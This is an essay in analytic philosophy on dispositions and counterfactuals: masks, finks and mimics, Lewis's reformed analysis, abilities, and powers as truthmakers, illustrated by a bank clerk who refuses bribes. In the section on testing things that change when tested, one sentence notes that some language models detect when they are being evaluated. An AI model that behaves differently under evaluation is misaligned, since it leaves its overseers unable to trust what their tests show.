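These arguments about consciousness also bear on the thesis that the clerk's present state settles what she would do. At 11:55 she is counting coins, and many of the brain cells that an offer would activate are silent. The thesis is false if her "present state" is only the activity in her brain at that moment. A second clerk could be counting coins with exactly the same pattern of firing but lack a connection that only an offer would bring into use. The first might refuse the offer and the second accept it. Maudlin makes the same point about his pinball machine, where the counterfactuals depend on its entire physical state, including the pins that the ball never touches.

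So the thesis has to count idle parts as well as active ones. Lewis's version already does, since an exact duplicate of the clerk has copies of her idle cells too. A perfect recording of every cell in her brain during 300 refusals would show only the pathways those offers used. To find out how she would respond to an untried offer, an investigator would also need to know how the idle cells are connected and how they would respond.

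Idle parts may matter more to character than to sensation. Maudlin accepts that intelligence depends on counterfactuals in a way that tickles and itches do not, though he finds it absurd that Olympia could solve a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out of the way and stupidly with them in place. But idle parts do seem to matter to honesty. Suppose two clerks refuse £50 with the same thoughts and the same brain activity, but one would have accepted £500. Many people would say that only the other clerk's refusal was honest, even though the clerks differed in something that neither used.

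It can also be unclear whether an idle part belongs to the agent. Olympia's copies of Klara could stand in another building, with the chains running under the street. Olympia would respond to every tape as before, but someone who took the arm to be the whole machine would have to say that its surroundings determine what it would do. Similarly, the clerk might have arranged to telephone her sister before answering any offer above £10,000. The sister is not part of the clerk, so an exact duplicate of the clerk with nobody to call might give a different answer.

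## From 1992: when the test changes or blocks the response

Many philosophers accepted something like the simple conditional analysis until the 1990s, when several of them published cases in which a thing has a disposition but the matching conditional is false, or the reverse. In some of these cases, the stimulus sets off a change in the thing itself. In others, something outside the thing blocks or imitates the response.

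### Masks, finks, antidotes and mimics

Mark Johnston published a case of blocking in 1992. Suppose someone packs a fragile glass so well that it would survive a blow. The packing doesn't toughen the glass, so the glass still seems disposed to break when struck, even though the conditional "if it were struck, it would break" is false. Johnston called this masking. Anthony notes in *Dispositions and modals* that in Johnston's own version the support was inside the glass, though not part of it.

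C. B. Martin's counterexample appeared in 1994, but philosophers had passed it around by word of mouth long before. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, quotes the main case, in which a dead wire is attached to an "electro-fink", a machine that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If a conductor touched the wire, current would flow, so the conditional is true even though the wire, which nothing is touching, is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire then has the disposition, but the conditional is false.

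One might object to the timing. If the reversed machine takes a moment to react, some current flows before the wire goes dead, and the conditional is true after all. If it reacts in no time, the example requires a strange kind of instantaneous causation, and perhaps we shouldn't trust our judgments about it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replied that many responses take time to complete. If the response is a current strong enough, for long enough, to electrocute someone, an ordinary circuit breaker can replace the machine, because it cuts the power before the response is complete.

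Alexander Bird's antidotes, from 1998, work like Johnston's masks. A poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, and it keeps this disposition even when an antidote saves the patient. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes another of Bird's examples, a pile of uranium above its critical mass. The uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but when radioactivity rises, boron rods slide into the pile and absorb the radiation. Bird concluded that a "causal chain can always be interfered with".

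Mimics are the reverse of masks. In an example that Lewis credits mostly to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam is within earshot and tears apart any dish that makes this sound. The dish would therefore break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

| Case | Disposition | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Packed glass (mask) | Present | False |
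| Poison with an antidote at hand (mask) | Present | False |
| Live wire on the reversed machine (fink) | Present | False |
| Dead wire on the original machine (fink) | Absent | True |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater (mimic) | Absent | True |

Some of these cases are fantastic, but the problem also arises in ordinary life. Michael Fara pointed out in 2005 that he is disposed to fall asleep when tired, and that street noise sometimes masks this disposition. Suppose the clerk would happily take a bribe, but the guard beside her would snatch the envelope away before she could reach it. The guard then masks her corruption. Her corruption would instead be finkish if any offer would frighten her into becoming honest before she could answer.

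### The sorcerer's glass

A defender of the simple analysis can say that we have misdescribed these things. Perhaps a wire that would go dead at a touch is not really disposed to conduct when touched, because we also have to count its disposition to go dead. Lewis answered with the sorcerer who would save a favorite glass by changing its structure the moment anyone struck it. The sorcerer has done nothing to this glass so far, and it is an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line. Lewis's argument goes roughly as follows:

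1. Exact duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions.
2. An unprotected glass from the production line is disposed to break when struck, and is not disposed to lose its fragility when struck.
3. So the same is true of the sorcerer's glass.
4. But the sorcerer's glass would not break if someone struck it.
5. So the simple conditional analysis is false.

The first step is the intrinsic dispositions thesis, which Lewis assumed without proof. He admitted that the case sets up a "tug-of-war" between the thesis and the simple analysis, and thought the analysis has the weaker pull. Anyone who thinks some dispositions are extrinsic will want a reason to think this one is intrinsic.

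Hájek disagrees, arguing that the sorcerer's glass is disposed to turn into a sturdy glass when struck, and so is not disposed to break. He compares it to a match that is disposed to light in his kitchen, though a duplicate in a vacuum is not. He adds that Lewis has little basis for insisting that dispositions are intrinsic, because Lewis analyzes them in terms of counterfactuals, whose truth depends on how similar whole worlds are to each other.

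But Hájek agrees that the sorcerer's glass is *fragile*. He concludes that "fragile" doesn't mean "disposed to break when struck", and that the simple analysis fails for the everyday word even if it works for the philosophers' phrase. He thereby concedes a good deal to Lewis. When the clerk's colleagues call her honest, they are using an everyday word, and they probably wouldn't withdraw it if they learned that a sorcerer planned to corrupt her as soon as an offer came.

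### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis thought that dispositions could still be analyzed with a better conditional. He started from the idea that a disposition has a causal basis, and tried to say what a basis is.

**The thing has some intrinsic property *B*.** Lewis illustrated "intrinsic" with Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who picked on Willie would regret it, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to his brother, because its basis is in the brother. Similarly, if a clerk would refuse large bribes only because she would call her sister, who would talk her out of them, then on Lewis's analysis the clerk is disposed to call her sister but not to refuse large bribes.

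**The thing keeps *B* for long enough.** The sorcerer's glass would lose its fragile structure if someone struck it. But if someone struck it *and* it kept that structure for as long as breaking takes, it would break. Both conditionals can be true, as Stalnaker's example of the soaked match showed.

**The stimulus and *B* would together cause the response.** Without this clause, *B* could be something irrelevant, such as the color of the glass. Suppose the sorcerer turned malicious and would make a sturdy glass brittle as soon as anyone struck it. If someone struck the glass and it kept its color, it would break, but its color would not have helped cause the break.

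***B* must include everything the thing itself contributes to the response.** Suppose a glass has thin walls but isn't brittle, and a spell would make it brittle the moment someone struck it. Its thin walls and the blow would then be among the causes of its breaking, yet it isn't fragile now. Lewis therefore required the stimulus and *B* together to include all the intrinsic properties of the thing that help cause the response, though they may leave out events outside it. He called this an "*x*-complete cause", where *x* is the thing.

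Put together, the analysis is that *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if:

- *x* has some intrinsic property *B* at *t*; and
- for some later time *t*′, if *s* happened to *x* at *t* and *x* kept *B* until *t*′, then *s* and *x*'s having *B* would be an *x*-complete cause of *x*'s giving *r*.

Lewis called this "an unlovely mouthful", but we can't simplify it by requiring that none of the glass's intrinsic properties change when someone strikes it. A glass that didn't change at all could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would never break. Likewise, the clerk could not understand or refuse an offer without some change in her brain. We have to hold fixed the part of her state that produces her refusals while the rest responds to the stranger.

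### Masks and luck

The reformed analysis handles finks well but has trouble with masks. The packed glass would keep its structure if someone struck it, but it still wouldn't break. Lewis responded by describing the stimulus more exactly. A poison is a substance disposed to kill if someone swallows it *without its antidote*, and a fragile glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it while it is unpacked. He suspected that the choice between this and talk of masks was only "book-keeping".

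The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions finds a tension between this and Lewis's use of the sorcerer. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is clearly disposed to break when struck. If the packed glass is not, then duplicates under the same laws differ in a disposition, which Lewis had said could not happen.

The list of exceptions may also be endless. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* repeats Stephen Mumford's point that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, and adds that even a complete description of the circumstances would not be enough if the laws leave the outcome to chance. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* tries another repair, asking what would happen if the stimulus affected the response only through the disposition's causal basis. This excludes a sorcerer who reacts to the blow by coating the glass.

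Mimics need a different treatment. The structure that gives the styrofoam dish its sound would help to cause its breaking, so Lewis accepted that the dish is disposed to end up broken. He suggested that "fragile" implies breaking by a certain "direct and standard process", and the Hater doesn't break the dish that way. Not every dispositional word requires a standard process. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills mostly by weakening the body's defenses against other infections. "Honest" seems to be more like "fragile", since a clerk who could never take a bribe because any mention of money made her faint would not be honest.

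Chance causes a further problem, even without sorcerers or machines. Hájek imagines a glass with a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck. Someone strikes it and it survives. The glass fails Lewis's test because nothing caused it to break, yet we call its survival lucky because it was fragile. Saying that a fragile glass would *probably* break if struck doesn't save the simple analysis. Suppose the glass has one strong spot, where it would almost certainly survive a blow. Then it isn't true that any blow would probably break it, but the glass is still fragile.

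### Ordinary conditions and habits

Sungho Choi defends the simple analysis by treating all the counterexamples the same way. In his view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without packing, and it would break then. Likewise, the dish is disposed to break when struck near the Hater. This is more uniform than Lewis's approach, which uses a separate device for each problem. The drawback is that a thing can gain or lose such a disposition when only its surroundings change.

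For everyday words, Choi adds a reference to ordinary conditions. A thing is fragile if it would break when struck in surroundings that people who have the concept of fragility regard as ordinary. For superconductivity, the people whose judgment counts are physicists. Choi accepts that a packed glass would not be fragile if packing were so common that people counted it as ordinary. By the same reasoning, if every bank put a guard beside every clerk, "corrupt" might stop applying to clerks who would take money as soon as the guard left. But many people will think the guards would only be hiding the corruption.

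Choi's definition is meant to avoid a common complaint about words like "normally". In *Teleological Dispositions*, Kroll asks why we say that a poison would normally have killed someone who took the antidote. The natural answer is that the poison is disposed to kill. But then we are using the disposition to decide what is normal, so we can't use what is normal to explain the disposition.

Fara replaced conditionals with habituals, sentences such as "John walks to school", which can be true even if John sometimes drives. On his account, something is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it *does* give that response to that stimulus. This allows for exceptions, as Ryle's inference tickets did. Fara argued that conditionals can't allow for them, because if a conditional and its "if" part are both true, the "then" part must be true,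 yet a tired person who is disposed to sleep when tired may lie awake. Anthony doubts that this is the main difference, since we mostly use counterfactuals when we assume that the "if" part is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more serious objection from Juhani Yli-Vakkuri, that Fara's account amounts to a conditional with "other things being equal" added, and that nobody can spell out this phrase without circularity. A related difficulty is that "The clerk refuses bribes" can be true even if nobody has offered her any, much as "This machine crushes oranges" can be true of a machine still in its box. In that case the sentence doesn't describe anything she has done, so we still need to know what makes it true.

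### A suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) thought that conditionals cover too few situations. Their argument relies on things with an "Achilles' heel". In Kroll's version, a concrete block can withstand any blow from a sledgehammer except one that lands on a certain spot with a certain force. By coincidence, any blow in the next two seconds would land there with that force. So the block would shatter if someone struck it now, but the coincidence does not make it disposed to shatter, even for those two seconds.

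The same could happen to the clerk who would take a bribe only from an old school friend who asks at the right moment. Suppose the moment is right and the friend is the only person near enough to make an offer. Then it may be true that she would accept a bribe if someone offered her one, but it would be misleading to say that she is disposed to take bribes.

Manley and Wasserman propose that something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would give that response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case is specific enough to settle everything that could affect the response. Context helps determine what proportion is suitable. Manley and Wasserman don't have to exclude cases with packing, sorcerers or guards, because a fragile glass can survive in some cases and still break in most.

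This also explains how dispositions can come in degrees. A glass is more disposed to break than a mug if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. The simple conditional analysis can't explain this, because a counterfactual is not more or less true of something. Anthony recommends using the same cases for every duplicate, because then duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions, as Lewis wanted.

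Counting the cases is harder. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, and the ways that break it and the ways that don't may form infinite sets of the same size. We therefore need to weight them, and different weightings can give very different answers. Suppose a clerk accepts every bribe of at least £10,000 and refuses every smaller one, and consider offers between £1 and £1 million. If we spread the offers evenly by the pound, she accepts 99 per cent of them. If we include as many offers between £1 and £10 as between £10 and £100, and so on up to £1 million, she accepts only a third, though nothing about her has changed. We could weight the offers by how often strangers actually make them, but then how corrupt she is would depend partly on their habits.

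Chance is a problem here too. Hájek notes that Barbara Vetter raised it against Manley and Wasserman in 2011. If the clerk has a 5 per cent chance of accepting in every case, there may be no case in which she *would* refuse. We could instead use her average chance of refusing across all the cases, but that would not show which offers tempt her.

### Interference from inside

The guard and the sorcerer are separate from what they interfere with, but a fink or mask might also be part of the agent. Suppose the clerk is greedy, but fear of prison always stops her from taking bribes. She might be disposed to take them, with fear masking the disposition, or she might not be disposed to take them at all.

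Choi and Toby Handfield would say that she is not, just as Choi denied that a glass that toughens itself when struck is fragile. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* takes the same view of a glass that the sorcerer has enchanted in advance, so that its own nature would turn it rubbery at the first blow. Choi suggests testing such cases by asking whether any exact duplicate under the same laws clearly has the disposition. Lewis's original glass passes because it has duplicates that no sorcerer is watching, while the enchanted glass fails because all its duplicates are enchanted too.

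Randolph Clarke disagrees. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) describes two of Clarke's examples. In one, a strong man acquires an intrinsic condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. In the other, the young Clarke breaks free in a game of American football and runs for the goal line, but drops the ball. Clarke thinks he was able to score and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked this ability.

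Choi objects that this way of talking would allow absurd dispositions. Aluminum would be disposed to rust, with its protective oxide layer masking the disposition, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky.

Kittle proposes a way to tell the good examples from the bad. To specify a disposition fully, we have to say in what circumstances it operates. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, so Choi's example is absurd only if both dispositions concern ordinary flying conditions. Dispositions also differ in how often the response has to follow. If a bird must fly in 90 per cent of the relevant cases to count as disposed to fly, it can't also be disposed to fall in most of them. But the same player might count as disposed to score by scoring in 30 per cent of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball by dropping it in 20 per cent. One disposition can then interfere with the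 other.

This seems right about the football player, though Choi could equally say that he has a certain chance of scoring. Turyn thinks that description is better, but offers drunkenness as a clearer case of internal interference. A drunk pianist doesn't lack the ability to play in the way that someone who has never had a lesson does.

This dispute doesn't affect the thesis that the clerk's present state settles what she would do. Her greed and her fear are both part of that state, and together they lead her to refuse. The dispute is about how to divide the state into traits. But the division is useful if one part is likely to change, as her fear would be if the bank stopped prosecuting anyone.

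The dispute matters more for Martin and Heil's reply to Kripke because, as Kittle points out, that reply depends on internal interference. If Choi and Handfield are right, a clerk who tends to forget to carry has only a disposition to give the answers she actually gives, not a power to add.

### What she could do if she tried

A clerk who always accepts may be able to refuse, and we blame her partly because we think she is. On the conditional analysis of ability, she is able to refuse just when she would refuse if she tried or, in some versions, if she chose to. Compatibilists, who think free will is possible in a deterministic world, have often liked this analysis because it can be true that she would have refused if she had tried, even if the past and the laws of nature determine that she accepts.

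A standard counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer (1968). Someone has such a horror of red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he can't choose to take one from a bowl. If he did choose to, he would have overcome his horror and would succeed. So the conditional is true, but he is unable to take one because he can't make the choice. Similarly, a clerk might be so terrified of a gangster that she can't try to refuse him. "She would refuse if she tried" doesn't imply that she is able to refuse.

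Once philosophers had separated dispositions from simple conditionals, some compatibilists tried again to explain abilities, this time in terms of dispositions. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) lists Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Fara as the leading examples. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) describes their shared idea that an agent is able to do something if and only if she has a disposition to do it when she tries, or when she has some other suitable motive. Vihvelin and Fara both link ability to trying. Smith focuses more on the capacity to form correct beliefs about what to do and to act on them. In *Rational Capacities*, he uses this capacity to distinguish people who fail to exercise self-control from people who have none.

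The new account does better than the old one when something outside the agent would interfere. In an example modeled on one of Harry Frankfurt's, Laertes is about to stab Hamlet, and Claudius has put a device in Laertes's brain that will force him to do it if he wavers. Laertes doesn't waver, so Claudius never uses the device. Frankfurt took such cases to show that someone can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. Smith replies that Claudius, like the sorcerer, would remove Laertes's capacity to hold back if Laertes were about to use it, but that Laertes has the capacity until then.

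Cohen and Handfield (2007) argue in *Finking Frankfurt* that this reply fails for another of Frankfurt's characters, the willing addict. She takes drugs because she wants to, and may not know she is addicted, but her addiction would force her to take them if she ever held back. She seems as responsible as Laertes. However, her addiction is part of her, so if there are no internal finks or masks, she has no disposition to abstain. Smith could treat the addiction as something outside her real self. But then an *unwilling* addict, who struggles against the drug and always loses, would also be able to abstain, and most people think he can't. The argument assumes that there are no internal finks or masks, so Clarke would not accept it.

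Clarke makes a different criticism of these accounts in *Dispositions, Abilities to Act, and Free Will* (2009). He accepts that one kind of capacity to act consists in having a disposition, but argues that this does not help settle the main disputes about free will. An opponent of compatibilism can agree that the clerk had a disposition to refuse if she tried, and still ask whether she was able to try, given the past and the laws. Lehrer's example of the sweets raises the same difficulty for dispositions as for conditionals, since the man with the horror of red sweets may well be disposed to take one when he tries, even if his horror makes him unable to try. Vetter and Jaster also find that dispositional accounts share some of the conditional account's problems.

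### Testing something that changes when tested

Suppose an electrician wants to know whether the wire on Martin's reversed machine is live, and touches it with a conductor 300 times. No current flows. By the rule for unbroken runs, this is good evidence that current flows on fewer than 1 per cent of touches while the machine is attached. But the wire was live before every touch, and more touches would not reveal this.

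This is worse than the problem Moore found, where one test could spoil another but the first response still revealed something about the starting state. With a fink, even the first response comes from a state that the test created.

The electrician could disconnect the machine and try again, or use a meter that detects the electric field around the wire without touching it. A bank can likewise remove a guard's influence by moving the clerk to a counter without one, but it can't remove interference that comes from the clerk herself. Suppose she refuses any offer she suspects is a test, and investigators always make her suspicious, much as some language models detect that they are being evaluated. Her 300 refusals then show how she responds to offers she suspects are tests, but not what she would do with a stranger she trusted.

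A test can also produce the behavior it is meant to detect. An undercover customer might keep raising his offer and telling the clerk that all her colleagues take money, until she gives in. Her acceptance would show that this treatment could corrupt her, but not that she was corrupt before he came. When a defendant pleads entrapment, American courts have to make this distinction, usually by asking whether the defendant was disposed to commit the crime before government agents suggested it. That requires evidence from before the agents approached the defendant.

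## From 1994: powers as the ground of counterfactuals

The simple conditional analysis used counterfactuals to explain dispositions. When it ran into problems, some philosophers proposed using dispositions to explain counterfactuals instead. They held that some or all basic properties are powers, whose nature is to produce certain effects. On this view, the clerk's own properties are enough to make it true that she would refuse a bribe, without any appeal to distant events or other possible worlds.

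The idea grew out of a theory about what properties are. Shoemaker (1980), in *Causality and properties*, observed that when one event causes another, it does so because of properties of the things involved. A branch blown against a window breaks it because the branch is massive and the window is fragile. Shoemaker argued that what a property can contribute to such effects makes it the property it is. *Goodbye, Humean Supervenience* places this theory among the many causal theories of the 1960s and 1970s, such as those of perception, knowledge and reference.

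Lewis, by contrast, thought that mass and charge could swap roles in another possible world. He accepted that we could then never know which property plays which role in our world, since all our evidence concerns what properties do. In *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007), Alexander Bird added that two different properties might actually both play the role of mass without any experiment being able to reveal it, and the word "mass" might then fail to name any one property. These problems don't arise if a property's role is part of what it is. But this argument won't persuade anyone who, like Lewis, accepts the ignorance.

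### The case of electric charge

Ellis and Lierse (1994), in *Dispositional essentialism*, applied a similar idea to physics. They argued that what makes something an electron is how it is disposed to interact with fields and other particles. They also argued against the demand for a categorical basis. Nearly all the most fundamental properties that physicists have found are dispositional, and Ellis and Lierse saw no good reason to expect categorical properties underlying them.

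According to Coulomb's law, the force between two charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ at a distance *r* is

*F* = *k* *q*₁*q*₂ / *r*²

where *k* is a constant. Two electrons a meter apart therefore repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸ newtons, and at two meters the force is a quarter of that. For a Humean, the charge itself has no necessary connection with these numbers, and under another law the same charge could make electrons attract each other. For Ellis and Lierse, a disposition to repel other electrons is part of what negative charge is, and Coulomb's law describes what charged things do because they are charged. They thought that laws are not things in the world but truths about it, and that these dispositional properties are what make them true.

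This requires a property to include the details of the law it guarantees. *The metaphysics of laws* (2014) explains that for mass to guarantee Newton's law of gravitation, it must include the value of the gravitational constant and the fact that the attraction weakens with the square of the distance. By the same reasoning, charge must include the value of *k* and the *r*² in Coulomb's law. In a world where repulsion weakened with the cube of the distance, particles would have a property like charge, but not charge itself. As *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (2021) summarizes the result, laws derive from dispositions and could not have been different.

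Many people will insist that electrons might have attracted one another. Jacobs (2009), in *A powers theory of modality*, answers that they are imagining a property other than charge. He borrows Peter van Inwagen's example of an imagined scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for transparent iron and holds up something that looks like a lump of glass. We can imagine this ceremony without imagining transparent iron. Jacobs adds that physicists had to discover what charge does and could still be wrong about it, which may be why its nature seems accidental.

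Lange asks about a universe containing a single electron. On this theory, the electron has its charge even when alone, so if there were a second electron, the two would repel each other as Coulomb's law describes. Humeans could get this result only by bringing in the laws of our own universe.

Ellis and Lierse thought that laws come from the powers of particular kinds of things, except for the conservation laws and Pauli's exclusion principle. They took these to describe the kind of world we live in.

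### All properties or only some

Coates (2017), in *Dispositional Essentialism and the Problem of Unmanifested Dispositions*, distinguishes philosophers such as Bird and Mumford, who think all fundamental natural properties are powers, from those such as Ellis and George Molnar, who think only some are. Ellis and Lierse counted spatial relations and structures as categorical. In their view, a thing's shape affects what happens, but only together with powers.

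Martin and Heil rejected the division of properties into powers and qualities. They held that every property is both, and that the two are not separate parts of it. Jacobs agrees. On this view, a ball's roundness is a quality of the ball, and the same roundness helps make it true that the ball would roll.

If only some properties are powers, the clerk's brain cells have powers but their arrangement is categorical, and her refusal depends on both. If all basic properties are powers, then distances and positions must be powers too or derive from them, which is harder to believe. For Martin and Heil, the arrangement is both a power and a quality, so we can describe it without mentioning what it would do, even though what we are describing is what would do it.

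### From charge to a clerk

Honesty is not much like charge. Ellis and Lierse were interested in dispositions that belong to natural kinds of process, such as beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron and its atomic number goes up by one. Their example of a process that is not a natural kind was cheating. People cheat in many ways, which we group together only because they all take illegal or immoral advantage of others. Similarly, vases, ecosystems, personalities and fabrics can all be fragile without sharing an intrinsic property. Honesty surely belongs with cheating and fragility, so on this view "honest" does not name a basic power.

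Powers can still ground the clerk's refusal. Ellis and Lierse allowed that an object's dispositions may depend on the powers and arrangement of its parts. Her brain cells signal to one another by moving charged particles across their membranes, and these particles move as they do partly because of their charge. The truthmaker for "she would refuse" would then include an enormous arrangement of particles and their powers. In effect, this keeps Armstrong's inner state but makes the laws part of it.

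One could instead say that the clerk has a power that does not come from her parts. The argument from physics does not support this view, because it relies on particles with no known parts.

### Truth conditions without possible worlds

Jacobs asks what makes it true that he might have been a truck driver. The natural answer is his height, strength and eyesight, and the way people build trucks. Philosophers who appeal to possible worlds say instead that he, or someone very like him, drives a truck in some possible world. Jacobs compares this to learning that a book deep in the rain forest contains a story in which he drives a truck. Nobody would think the story is the reason he could have been a truck driver. Stalnaker could reply that facts about Jacobs determine which worlds are relevant, but then those facts seem to be what makes the claim true.

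In Jacobs's own theory, the "if" part of a counterfactual and the context together pick out a complex of properties. The counterfactual is true just when this complex is a power, *every* exercise of which would bring about what the "then" part describes. His formal version goes roughly as follows:

- A *stage* is a finite, consistent description of some properties.
- A *chain* is an endless series of stages, each of which is a power to bring about the next.
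- "If *A* were so, *C* would be so" is true when, in every chain where *A* is true at the first stage that settles whether *A*, *C* is true at the next stage.

Suppose someone asks what the clerk would do if a stranger offered her £5,000. From the context, we also assume that her brain is as it actually is and that the bank is having an ordinary day. If this complex could lead only to a refusal, her colleagues are right that she would refuse. If it leaves a 5 per cent chance that she accepts, she accepts in some of the chains, and "she would refuse" is false. So grounding such claims in powers doesn't prevent chance from making them false. Ellis and Lierse recognized chancy powers, which they called propensities. For example, a radium atom has a certain chance of decaying within any given time, whatever its surroundings, and as far as we know nothing causes it to decay when it does.

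Barbara Vetter's *Potentiality* (2015) starts from a weaker kind of power, a potentiality, which has a manifestation but no stimulus. Potentialities come in degrees, so a wine glass has more potentiality to break than a desk. Something is possible if a thing has a potentiality for it, or a potentiality to acquire such a potentiality, and so on. A counterfactual is true if no chain of potentialities contains its "if" part and the denial of its "then" part.

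Vetter's rule handles claims like "If she had accepted, two and two would still have made four" better than Jacobs's does. Jacobs requires the chain to bring about the "then" part, but no power brings it about that two and two make four, so Jacobs sets mathematics aside. Vetter requires only that no chain makes the claim false. Charge is harder for her, because a thing with a mere potentiality to repel electrons might not repel them. She therefore treats charge as a potentiality of the highest possible degree to exert the force that Coulomb's law gives at every distance. A potentiality of that degree can't fail to show itself, so it is hard to distinguish from a necessity.

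Neither theory can count every chain. In some chains, presumably, kidnappers are holding the clerk's son and she takes the money, but these shouldn't make it false that she would refuse an ordinary offer. We have to ignore chains that are too unlike the actual situation, so we need a standard of similarity, as Lewis did. Jacobs tries to exclude such chains by having the context fill in the "if" part as normally as possible, but he explains "normal" as close to how things actually are.

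Some counterfactuals also concern the whole universe, such as "If Nixon had pressed the button, energy would still have been conserved throughout history." A chain that settles whether this is true has to cover an entire history, and it is hard to see how such a chain differs from a possible world. Defenders of powers can accept possible worlds if these consist of what powers could bring about. They can then no longer claim to do without possible worlds, but they can still claim that powers make counterfactuals true.

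Another view keeps the link between properties and counterfactuals but treats the counterfactuals as more basic. *What Are Dispositional Properties?*, by Tugby, discusses Ann Whittle's proposal that elastic things form a set because they would all stretch if pulled, and that no deeper property explains why they would. Tugby finds this coherent but objects that it doesn't explain why a thing has the dispositions it has, or why certain dispositions go together, as when whatever repels electrons also attracts protons.

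### Powers all the way round

If every property is only a power, there may seem to be nothing for the powers to change. For example, one electron might push another and give it a new property. If this property is only a power to affect other things, and the effects are only further powers, it is hard to say what has happened.

Richard Swinburne raised a version of this objection in *Properties, causation, and projectibility* (1980), a reply to Shoemaker. Swinburne argued that we learn what powers things have from their effects. But each effect is a matter of something having a property, and if that property is also only a power, we have to look for *its* effects, and so on forever. He concluded that nobody would ever be justified in saying that a thing has a power.

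Bird replied that a property's place in the whole network of powers can determine what it is, as long as no other property has the same place. Tugby supports a similar reply with a model of Richard Holton's from 1999. Suppose that four sentences describe everything about a world, and that each is equivalent to a counterfactual about two of the others:

- *P*: if *R* were true, *S* would be true.
- *Q*: if *S* were true, *R* would be true.
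- *R*: if *P* were true, *Q* would be true.
- *S*: if *Q* were true, *P* would be true.

Holton showed that four possible worlds can satisfy these definitions without contradiction. In one such arrangement, the worlds sit at the corners of a square, and worlds that are farther apart are less similar. Going around the square, none of the sentences is true at the first corner, *P* and *S* are true at the second, all four are true at the third, and *Q* and *R* are true at the fourth. For example, *P* is true at the second corner because the nearest corner where *R* is true is the third, and *S* is also true there.

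So the circle is consistent, but this arrangement would not satisfy Bird. If we swap *P* with *Q* and *S* with *R*, the definitions and the square stay the same, so the structure doesn't distinguish *P* from *Q*. The actual network of powers would have to be less symmetrical. Even then, many people will feel that something is missing. Ellis and Lierse can answer them more easily, because they don't regard position as a power, and when one electron pushes another, the second changes its position. Martin and Heil can say that the second electron gains a new quality.

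### Refusals that never happen

Suppose the clerk dies without ever receiving an offer. If some of her properties were powers to refuse, they seem to have pointed to an event that never happened. Armstrong found this unacceptable in an irreducible disposition. As Coates explains, the supposed difficulty is that a power is related to its manifestation, and nothing can be related to what doesn't exist.

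Jacobs denies that having a power involves any such relation. Other philosophers believe that properties can exist even if nothing ever has them, so an electron's charge could point to a property instead of a missing event. Coates's own reply is that a power needs only the *possibility* of its manifestation, not a particular event.

Coates thinks a better objection remains. If what charge *is* depends on what it could bring about, then possibilities that never come true help to explain the nature of actual things. Coates finds this very hard to believe and thinks it conflicts with some of the main reasons for believing in basic powers. It may seem less of a problem to those who already accept that an electron is what it is because of what it would do.

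### When something interferes

Schrenk points out an irony in the case for powers. Its defenders used antidotes and similar examples to argue against the simple conditional analysis, yet Bird and Ellis went on to claim that a thing with a power *must* manifest it when it receives the stimulus. If an antidote can make it false that a poison *would* kill, it can certainly make it false that the poison *must* kill.

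Even electrons have this problem. If we put one electron a meter to the left of another, we expect the second to move right. But if a third electron is a meter to the right of the second, the forces cancel and the second stays where it is. A defender of the powers view can say that charge is a power to exert a force, and that both forces were present. This is plausible for electrons, but the clerk's colleagues mean that she would refuse, not just that she has a tendency to refuse, which something else might cancel.

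The obvious repair is to say that the manifestation must follow *if nothing interferes*. Schrenk compares the result to Carnap's reduction sentences, since it tells us only part of what the power is. That isn't a problem for people who never wanted to define powers in other terms. But to guarantee the manifestation, the new condition has to exclude interference from anywhere that an influence could arrive from in time, even at the speed of light. If the clerk takes ten seconds to answer, this region extends three million kilometers in every direction. The state of the whole region then makes her refusal necessary, not just her power and the offer. Schrenk contrasts this with the claim that electrons must be negatively charged, which remains true whatever surrounds them.

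Austin (2014), in *The Truthmaking Argument Against Dispositionalism*, uses interference to argue against powers as truthmakers. A power was supposed to make its counterfactual true by itself, but the counterfactual can be false while the power is present. Austin considers two replies. One is that a truthmaker need not guarantee the truth it makes true. Austin thinks this is special pleading unless there is a reason for it other than saving the theory. The other, which Jacobs has also defended, is to change the counterfactual by making its "if" part mention everything causally relevant and rule out anything else, so the power could guarantee it. Austin answers that this only moves the outside conditions elsewhere, and that they are still part of what makes the original, shorter counterfactual true.

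The objection seems right about the colleagues' sentence, which is true partly because no sorcerer or kidnapper is waiting for an offer. But it doesn't refute the thesis about the clerk's present state, because the thesis already includes the surroundings in its "if" part.

### What a duplicate would do

If the clerk's basic properties are powers, any exact duplicate of her has the same powers, and Lewis's condition about laws adds little. The glass that bends under different laws would not be a duplicate of our fragile glass, however similar it looked. Particle collisions in another galaxy also could not affect what the clerk would do, because the particles in her brain would have the power to scatter to the left.

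The laws that Ellis and Lierse attribute to the world as a whole may be an exception. If a duplicate of the clerk could exist in a world where energy is not conserved, she might behave differently there. Ellis and Lierse could reply that such laws also limit what kinds of things a world can contain, so that world might be unable to contain a duplicate of her.

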